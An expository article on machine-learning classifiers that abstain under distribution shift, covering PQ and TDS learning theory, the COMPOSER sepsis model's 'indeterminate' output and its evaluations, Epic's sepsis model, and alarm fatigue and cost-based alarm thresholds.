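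The true rule must also belong to the chosen family. Suppose the best rule in the family is wrong on 1% of cases in both training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some such problems no method can keep the refusal rate on familiar cases and the error rate on new ones below a combined 3.5%, however much data it has. Rejectron's upper bounds rise to 30% for errors and 57% for refusals, and the designer must know the 1% figure in advance.

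A larger family is more likely to contain the true rule, but its VC dimension is higher. With 100,000 examples, the bound reaches 100% at a VC dimension of about 1,000, and a modern neural network's VC dimension is usually far higher.

The system needs a batch of test cases before it answers. Some tasks allow this, and others can apply the method after answers have been given. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter could check each day's images and flag suspicious groups for inspection, and that spotting a cluster of odd lung scans would be valuable even in hindsight. The first patient with a new disease gets little protection, because one scan does not form a cluster. The guarantee also permits some errors, so in a batch of 100,000 scans, 1,000 cases of a new disease could all get wrong answers without breaking the 5.9% limit.

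Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning when the training data leave out a group of people. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs and is highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. Refusing to classify those faces would avoid some errors but deny dark-skinned people the service, so the researchers recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

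### The cost of computation

Rejectron's second step is hard to compute. It requires finding the best classifier for a data set that may have no perfect classifier, and for some very simple families of classifiers this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this step with an easier one. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows.

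1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Split all inputs into those that it answers "yes" and those that it answers "no".
3. Within each part, train a model to tell test cases from training examples, with a heavy penalty for flagging a training example. Refuse whatever it flags, and repeat.

The split matters because one simple model may be unable to separate training cases from new ones. Suppose each rule in the family is a straight line through the centre of a page, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Opposite points always get opposite answers. If the training data contain one pair of opposite points and the test cases add another pair, no such line has both training points on one side and both new points on the other. After the split, each part contains one training point and one new point, which a line can separate.

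Kalai and Kanade also show that PQ learning is at least as hard as learning with errors of only one kind, the problem Slice-and-Dice has to solve. This makes PQ learning hard even for some simple families of rules. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "yes if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present", are easy to learn in the ordinary setting. But a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would yield a fast ordinary learner for rules of the form "yes if at least one of several conjunctions holds". Researchers have long looked for such a learner without finding one.

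Faster algorithms exist if the training distribution has a convenient known form, such as a bell curve, while the test distribution remains arbitrary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first ones, which also work when an adversary picks the test cases one by one. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster ones for several families of rules. For rules made of several conjunctions, the exponent in the running time used to grow with the square root of the rule's size and now grows with the square of the logarithm of that size.

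The method first fits a classifier. For each answer, it then searches the cases with that answer for a simple formula that takes much larger values on test cases than on training examples. It refuses the test cases with extreme values and repeats the search until no such formula remains. The designer chooses a factor R, which limits refusals on familiar cases to about 1/R but lets errors on new cases grow to about R times the training error. If a rule in the family is exactly right and the fitted classifier errs on 0.1% of familiar cases, R = 20 limits refusals on familiar cases to about 5% and errors on new cases to about 2%. These are theorems about idealised data, and hospital images and handwriting do not follow the distributions they require.

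### Refusing a whole batch

A coarser option is to accept or reject the whole test batch. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced this approach, called TDS learning. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. If the test and training distributions are the same, the learner must accept with high probability. The paper gives efficient algorithms for several families of classifiers under convenient training distributions, and proves that for some other families TDS learning is harder than ordinary learning.

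Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when the training distribution can be anything, deciding once whether to refuse a whole batch is not fundamentally easier than deciding for each case. They show that an efficient TDS learner, which decides for the batch, can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, which decides for each case.

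If the TDS learner accepts the batch, the PQ learner uses its classifier and refuses nothing. Suppose instead that it rejects a batch of m cases. Replace m familiar cases with test cases one at a time, and the chance of rejection climbs from near 0 to a high value over m steps, so some single step raises it by roughly 1/m. That step gives a test that can tell one familiar case from one new case slightly better than chance. By combining many such weak tests, the algorithm divides the inputs into regions and treats each according to its contents:

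- Where the TDS learner accepts, the algorithm uses that learner's answers.
- Where nearly all the cases come from the test batch, it refuses.
- Where nearly all the cases come from the training data, it gives any answer, because too few test cases fall there to matter.

This result extends the evidence of hardness to TDS learning, even for halfspaces, which separate "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary. But Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently, with no assumption about either distribution, if it can get the right answers to inputs of its own choosing before it sees the test cases.

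### Warning only of harmful changes

The betting test for data streams responds to any change that affects the scores, including harmless ones. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) adapts Rejectron's rival classifiers to make a more selective test, called Detectron. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes the method as training a second model, the critic, to disagree with the deployed model on new unlabelled cases. If the critic disagrees much more often than it would on familiar cases, the test flags the shift as harmful.

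Suppose that critics trained against batches of 50 familiar patients usually disagree with the deployed model on about five, and on more than nine only 5% of the time. If a critic disagrees on 20 of 50 new patients, the training data do not determine many of the new diagnoses, and the clinic should stop relying on the model for these patients. If the new patients are older but the training data still determine their diagnoses, the critic can disagree on only a few and does not trigger the alarm.

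The 2025 paper applies the test to heart-disease records with batches of 10, 20 and 50 patients, far fewer than Rejectron's bound requires. It compares two ways of training the critic when there are five levels of severity to predict. Like Rejectron, the test assumes that the right answer for each input has not changed. *Learning When to Stop (2026)* extends abstention under arbitrary change to sequences of actions, where a system can hand control to an expert partway through.

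## Sepsis warnings that can return "indeterminate"

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk from the electronic record. These programs give many false alarms, partly because records are incomplete and hospitals differ in what they measure and when. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, which assesses adults in emergency departments and intensive care units every hour. It returns "indeterminate" when a patient's record is too unlike a stored collection of examples. COMPOSER can do this for a single patient, whereas Rejectron needs a batch of new cases before it can refuse any.

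### From a patient's record to a warning

COMPOSER uses 34 vital signs and laboratory results, and six background variables such as age. It has three modules.

1. The input module expresses each measurement as a distance from the average and shrinks it towards zero as it gets older. A small neural network then condenses the record into 40 numbers.
2. The conformal module compares those numbers with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the record fits neither set, the program returns "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.
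3. If the record fits at least one set, another small network computes a risk score between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold triggers a warning.

The input module multiplies each measurement by 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−a²d/24))), where d is its age in hours and a is a constant learned for each variable. If a is 1, a fresh measurement keeps its full value, a day-old one keeps 54% and a two-day-old one 24%. This lets the network discount old data without learning directly from how often staff take measurements. Doctors test sicker patients more often, but testing habits vary between hospitals, so a model that relied on testing frequency could fail at another hospital.

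The conformal module compares records by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their 40 numbers have the same proportions and 0 when the two lists are perpendicular as vectors. A record's nonconformity score is minus the sum of its similarities to the other records in a set. For each set, the p-value is the share of stored examples that score at least as high as the new record. COMPOSER refuses to predict only if the p-value is 0.05 or less for both sets.

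Suppose each set holds 99 examples. If three septic examples and 20 non-septic ones are at least as odd as a new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.20. The patient fits the non-septic set, so the program computes a risk score, which may still be high enough for a warning. If only two non-septic examples were at least as odd, the result would be "indeterminate". The program does only novelty rejection, so a patient who fits both sets gets a prediction even if the risk score falls right at the threshold.

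### What the p-value guarantees

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this kind of test. With n calibration cases, all of them familiar, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as odd as the new case) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration cases, a p-value of 0.05 or less means that at most four of them are as odd as the new case, so the new case is among the five oddest of the hundred. A familiar case ranks that high 5% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for prediction sets. A system that refuses at this level therefore wrongly refuses at most 5% of familiar cases, even if its score measures oddness poorly.

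COMPOSER's formula omits the added 1 and divides by the number of stored examples. With 20 examples, this would raise the limit on wrongful refusals from 5% to 9.5%. With 1,000, the limit would be 5.1%, so the omission matters only for small sets.

Like marginal coverage, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Bates and colleagues construct larger p-values that keep the rate within the limit for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but they catch fewer outliers.

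No such limit exists for unfamiliar cases, and how many the test catches depends entirely on the score. Suppose the stored examples form two equal clusters, with a similarity of 1 within each cluster and 0 between them. Each example then has an average similarity of about 0.5 to the rest. A new record halfway between the clusters has a similarity of 0.71 to every example, so the test rates it as more typical than any of them, although no stored patient resembles it. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so the p-value would stay the same if a data error multiplied all 40 numbers by ten.

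If 10 of 1,000 patients are unfamiliar and the test flags all ten, it may also flag about 50 familiar ones, so five in six flags would be mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the share of mistakes to 10%. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.1 × k/1,000, and flags the k patients with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds on average for conformal p-values, even though these p-values all depend on the same calibration cases. To flag ten patients, the procedure needs p-values of 0.001 or less, which are possible only with at least 999 calibration cases.

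Sharing calibration cases does invalidate some other methods, such as Fisher's test, which combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

### How often COMPOSER refuses

Shashikumar and colleagues used the records of 515,720 patients in six cohorts, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments. They trained COMPOSER on 80% of the patients in the first San Diego cohorts, and tested it on the other 20%, on later San Diego patients, and on 376,111 patients at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Across more than 6 million hourly predictions, it returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic ones. The ranges across cohorts were:

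| Setting | Non-septic hours refused | Septic hours refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Every figure is above 5%, even for San Diego patients like those in the training data. The theorem doesn't apply, because the stored examples are not a random sample of patients. Shashikumar and colleagues selected them by how much data was missing and how far off the network's predictions were, using the cut-offs that gave the best F2 score, a measure of accuracy that counts missed cases more heavily than false alarms. COMPOSER therefore checks whether a record resembles those the model handled well, and an ordinary patient with few test results may fail that check. The stored examples also came from the network's training data, so the network may treat them differently from new records.

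Choosing the two sets separately let the designers keep refusals lower for septic patients. In the median cohort, 1.1% of septic patients had all of their septic hours refused. At Emory, which had 22,367 septic patients, that share would be about 250 people with no prediction while they were septic.

The published accuracy table probably describes only the hours COMPOSER answered, because it covers about 4.9 million hours, roughly what remains of 6 million after the refusals. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER detected 78.9% of septic hours, which would be about 69% if the septic hours it declined to classify counted as missed.

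### Did refusing cause the drop in false alarms?

At Emory, COMPOSER gave far fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network with the same inputs. In intensive care, its rate was 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85.5% lower than the simpler network's 0.296. In the emergency department, its rate was 0.038, 77.9% lower than the simpler network's 0.172.

These drops are not the effect of abstention alone, because the comparison network also lacked COMPOSER's input module. COMPOSER's training settings also list a domain classifier, which designers normally use to make a network represent records from different hospitals similarly. A cleaner experiment would run COMPOSER with and without its refusals (an ablation), but the main text doesn't report one.

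Abstention can prevent alarms only in the hours COMPOSER refuses, so the refusal rates give some idea of how much it could have contributed. For refusals alone to explain the drop in false alarms in intensive care, the simpler network would have had to raise a false alarm in more than nine in ten of the non-septic hours that COMPOSER refused, compared with about three in ten hours overall. In the emergency department, it would have had to do so in more than eight in ten. Odd records may well cause more false alarms than ordinary ones, but these shares seem too high, so the other differences between the models probably matter too.

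The drop is also hard to reconcile with the share of warnings that were correct, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3% in Emory's intensive care units. If both measures described the same warnings, the number of correct warnings would also have fallen by about 84%, so Shashikumar and colleagues probably calculated the two measures differently.

Among the later San Diego patients, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms in intensive care than a commercial model from Epic, which makes the hospital's record system. In the emergency department, the two models had almost the same false alarm rates, 0.047 and 0.05 per patient-hour.

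### Deployment in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, a warning appeared with the main reasons for it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares the next 145 days with the previous 705. It includes 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 before the change and 1,152 after it.

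In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before COMPOSER and 9.5% after. For groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, so a fall of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Boussina and colleagues published a larger estimate, a reduction of 1.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), because they compared the 9.5% with a forecast of 11.4% without COMPOSER. The forecast came from a statistical model fitted to the earlier months, which allowed for season, patient numbers, age, other illnesses and COVID-19. The difference between forecast and actual mortality amounts to 22 deaths.

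Some adjustment is reasonable, because the later period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the forecast was based on only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

The study had no comparison group from the same months, so it cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes. Along with the warnings, nurses received training and regular feedback, which may have made them more alert to sepsis in general. Still, the share of patients who received the full recommended set of early tests and treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, an improvement that could save lives.

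The warnings may also have changed who counted as septic. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and a warning can prompt a doctor to order both. Any milder cases added this way would lower average mortality even if the warnings saved no lives. The number of septic patients did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter could explain this, and the patients' measured severity was about the same in both periods. Boussina and colleagues did not study patients who triggered a warning but did not have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

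The study provides no evidence on whether returning "indeterminate" is useful. It compares care with and without COMPOSER, and doesn't report how many patients got an indeterminate result or what happened to them. Its description of the warning mentions no separate notice for these patients, so nurses may not have been able to tell them from patients with low scores.

### Sending borderline scores to a language model

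In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) extended COMPOSER with a language model that reads clinical notes. The new system, COMPOSER-LLM, uses the language model when a patient's risk score is ambiguous, between 0.5 and 0.75. A score above 0.75 triggers a warning immediately. Indeterminate patients get no score, so the language model does not help with the cases that COMPOSER flags as unfamiliar.

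1. For each of about fifty signs and symptoms, the language model searches the notes and reports whether the patient has it. It does this three times and the majority answer counts.
2. A formula based on Bayes' rule uses the findings to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and a blood clot in the lung.
3. The system issues a warning if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

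In a six-week test on 754 emergency patients in 2024, COMPOSER alone and COMPOSER-LLM both detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. The share of warnings that were correct was 25.1% with COMPOSER alone and 58.2% with COMPOSER-LLM. The system detected only 34.4% of cases in an earlier set of patients when it just asked the language model whether a borderline patient had sepsis. Shashikumar and Nemati found in *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* that a much smaller language model worked about as well in the system.

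The 58.2% is probably too high because the scoring rules differed for patients with and without sepsis. For a patient with sepsis, a warning counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the warning would reach a nurse in real use but not count as a false alarm. On the other hand, two doctors who reviewed 50 of the false alarms agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so a warning might still have been useful.

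The system ran silently during the test, so staff never saw its warnings and the test could not measure their effect on survival. A later study at the same university used language models to assess the care of patients with severe sepsis and give doctors prompt feedback (UC San Diego Health, 2026), but it did not test the warnings.

### What to do with an indeterminate patient

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In their figures for Emory's intensive care units, 0.9% of hours with a low score were septic, compared with 24% of hours with a warning. Combining the refusal rates with the overall frequency of sepsis gives roughly 1.5% for indeterminate hours.

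Treating every indeterminate result as an alarm would therefore be excessive. In a twenty-bed unit, about five patients would have indeterminate results at any time, and nearly all would be free of sepsis. But 1.5% is an average over all indeterminate results, many of which may reflect missing data. A patient with an illness the system has never encountered could be in much greater danger, and past records cannot show how much.

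Shashikumar and colleagues suggest grouping indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, with a recommended action for each group. For example, staff could order blood tests for a patient with a sparse record, and a doctor might examine one whose record is complete but unusual. They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate results, since a rise could be a reason to retrain the model.

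Staff may also misread a refusal. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in an online survey. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI model gave a score for each. Each clinician treated three patients without the model, then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. For the other, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

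| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without the model. They had all acknowledged beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken it to mean that the condition was absent, or may have focused on the conditions whose scores they could see. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the groups also differed in age and profession.

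The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from that baseline. COMPOSER also makes only one prediction per patient, so when it returns "indeterminate", there are no other scores on the screen to draw attention away from sepsis. But if nurses do read "indeterminate" as "no sepsis", about 250 septic patients at Emory would have been at risk of delayed treatment.

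## Hospital alarms: choosing between missed cases and alarm fatigue

A hospital warning system raises an alarm when a patient's score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more patients but also causes more false alarms, and people who receive many false alarms tend to respond late, carelessly or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" result does not remove the problem, because the software still has to apply a threshold to every patient whose record looks familiar.

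### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, counting an alert whenever the score reached 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. In an editorial on the study, Habib (2021) reports that the model flagged 33% of septic patients (its sensitivity). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

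Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. For every 1,000 stays, the model flagged about 180 patients, of whom about 22 had sepsis, and missed about 45 others who had it.

Moving the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms, and the trade-off is worse if the score ranks patients badly. A common measure of ranking, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic's fact sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

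Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caught fewer than 33% of cases. The 183 patients amount to about one for every 38 of the roughly 6,900 alerts.

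Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. At other hospitals, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

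A later Michigan study found that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's scores may have reflected doctors' suspicions, as shown by the care they ordered, which would make the scores least useful for cases that nobody suspects.

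### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. It ranked patients better than the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

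| Health system | Threshold score | Visits with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

The last column counts every score above the threshold. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cause many alerts.

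A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three hospitals. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases, or raise far more alarms, than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

The second version also abstains during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Its scores are unreliable then, so the researchers discarded them on Epic's advice. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases from the study, depending on the site. Counting those cases as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%, although staff may already have suspected an infection in many of these patients.

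The accuracy figures may also be too high because, as with COMPOSER's warnings, an alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### Alarms at the bedside

Sepsis alerts add to a much larger number of alarms from heart and breathing monitors. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, and 381,560 of them were audible. They reported 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

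Nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with Epic's model in San Diego intensive care units, where Epic's alert produced 0.132 false alarms per patient-hour, or about 63 a day in a twenty-bed unit. The same unit would have about 3,740 audible monitor alarms a day at the rate Drew and colleagues measured.

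Estimates of the share of useless alarms depend on the definition. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety*. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. Both estimates can be right, because a monitor may correctly detect a brief drop in oxygen that needs no treatment.

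Ignored alarms have contributed to deaths. In 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. The Joint Commission (2013) reported more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a federal database over four years, although Becker's ASC Review gives the period as five and a half years. The commission's own database listed 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of them deaths, according to ECRI (2013).

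These events are underreported, but "alarm-related" may also cover more than ignored alarms. The counts also don't show how the risk grows with the number of alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms increase fatigue, but they have not established by how much and have no agreed way to measure it.

### Why most alarms for rare cases are false

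Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are novel, and a detector catches 90% of novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, so 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are true.

To make half the alarms real while still catching 90 cases, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms. That is a false-alarm rate of 90/99,900, or about 0.09%, more than fifty times lower. If the designer controls the rate with conformal p-values, a cut-off that low requires more than 1,100 familiar calibration cases.

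Raising the threshold of the same detector would also make it catch fewer novel cases. Suppose the scores of familiar cases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of novel cases follow the same curve with a mean of 2.93. A threshold of 1.645 gives the 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate above. For half the alarms to be real, the threshold has to rise to about 3.4, where the detector catches only 31 of the 100 novel cases. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the general point that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

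### The threshold that costs least

The threshold with the lowest expected loss depends on how common novel cases are and on the loss from each type of error. Let π be the share of cases that are novel, M the loss from missing one and F the loss from a false alarm. Let f₁(s) be the density of the score s among novel cases and f₀(s) its density among familiar ones.

At a given score, raising no alarm has an expected cost proportional to π f₁(s) M, and raising one has an expected cost proportional to (1 − π) f₀(s) F. The alarm is cheaper when

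f₁(s) / f₀(s) > ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the score is among novel cases as among familiar ones. As with Chow's rule, choosing the option with the lower expected loss at every score minimises the total expected loss.

If 1 case in 1,000 is novel and a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, the ratio must exceed 999/500, or about 2. The table applies the formula to the detector with bell-curve scores, for 100,000 cases of which 100 are novel.

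| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Lowest likelihood ratio for an alarm | Novel cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 67 | 640 | 9.4% |
| 500 | 2 | 89 | 4,450 | 2.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 98 | 18,000 | 0.5% |

If a missed case is expensive enough, the cheapest policy gives almost nothing but false alarms, provided that someone responds to all of them.

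The risk levels that justify an alarm depend on how common sepsis is on the ward. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* describes a test that sorts patients into four risk levels, with likelihood ratios of 0.1, 0.5, 2.1 and 8.3. Suppose a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms. On a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis, an alarm is justified when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.66, so staff should respond to the top two levels. Where 2% have it, the ratio must exceed 2.45, so only the top level justifies an alarm.

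### What nobody can measure about unforeseen cases

For sepsis, a hospital can use its own records to estimate everything in the formula except the costs. For unforeseen cases, it can measure only f₀, the scores of familiar cases, which give the false-alarm rate at any threshold. It has no records for estimating π or f₁, and it can only guess the cost of missing an unknown kind of case.

An error in π matters as much as an equal error in the estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. The best threshold is then in the middle row of the table if 1 in 1,000 cases is novel, the top row if 1 in 10,000 is, and the bottom row if 1 in 100 is. Because nobody knows π, the right false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 18%.

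The detection rate can also be much lower than assumed without anyone noticing. Suppose the novel cases score only 1 above the familiar average instead of 2.93. At a threshold of 1.645, the detector catches 26 of them instead of 90, and total alarms fall from 5,085 to 5,021. This drop of 64 would be indistinguishable from chance, because the number of false alarms varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 69.

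Reviewing every alarm would find the 26 novel cases that were flagged, but it wouldn't show whether there were 29 novel cases in total or 100. To estimate the total, reviewers would also have to check unflagged cases. In this example, 74 of the roughly 95,000 unflagged cases are novel, so a random check of 1,000 would find none of them nearly half the time. A designer can also leave a known disease out of the training data and measure how often the detector flags it, though that disease may be easier or harder to detect than the next unknown one.

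### How people respond to false alarms and rare targets

The cost formula assumes that people respond to every alarm. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy. The detector's 5,085 alarms included 90 novel cases. A reviewer who responded to that share of the alarms, and could not tell true from false, would check about 90 alarms and find one or two of the novel cases.

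Ignoring alarms frees attention for other work. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes an experiment in which student pilots performed a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and did better at the flying task.

The type of error matters as well as the number. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two driving experiments. In the first, early warnings helped people find a road hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In the second, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings did not help at any level of reliability. Hazard frequency also differed between the experiments, so false alarms may not be the only cause of the different results.

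People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which observers missed about 10% of common targets but 30% to 40% of rare ones. Observers could usually tell rare targets from other items about as well as common ones, but they required more evidence before reporting one. In a baggage-screening task, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

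Caruso and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which observers became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each case whether they had been right. A nurse who checks an alarm usually gets this kind of feedback by finding that the patient is fine. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

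### When a more sensitive detector catches less

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add human behaviour to the cost calculation. In their version of the fable, responding to a warning costs the villagers $60 in lost work, and a wolf attack costs $600 in sheep. If everyone always responds, the boy should warn whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 60/600, or 10%.

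Roulston and Smith then let q, the chance that villagers respond, depend on the warning threshold w. With forecast probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost as a fraction of the loss is

1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

where c is the cost of responding divided by the loss, here 0.1. They assume q = w, so a boy who warns at 10% gets a response one time in ten. The cheapest threshold is then about 59%. Putting $600 into the formula gives these average costs per forecast:

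- $300 with no warnings at all
- $276 with warnings at 10% and villagers who respond one time in ten
- $199 with warnings at 59%
- $57 with warnings at 10% and villagers who always respond

Raising the threshold recovers only part of the loss caused by ignored warnings, and even less when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. In that case, Roulston and Smith find that adjusting the threshold cuts costs by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are almost never issued. Unforeseen cases may well meet both conditions.

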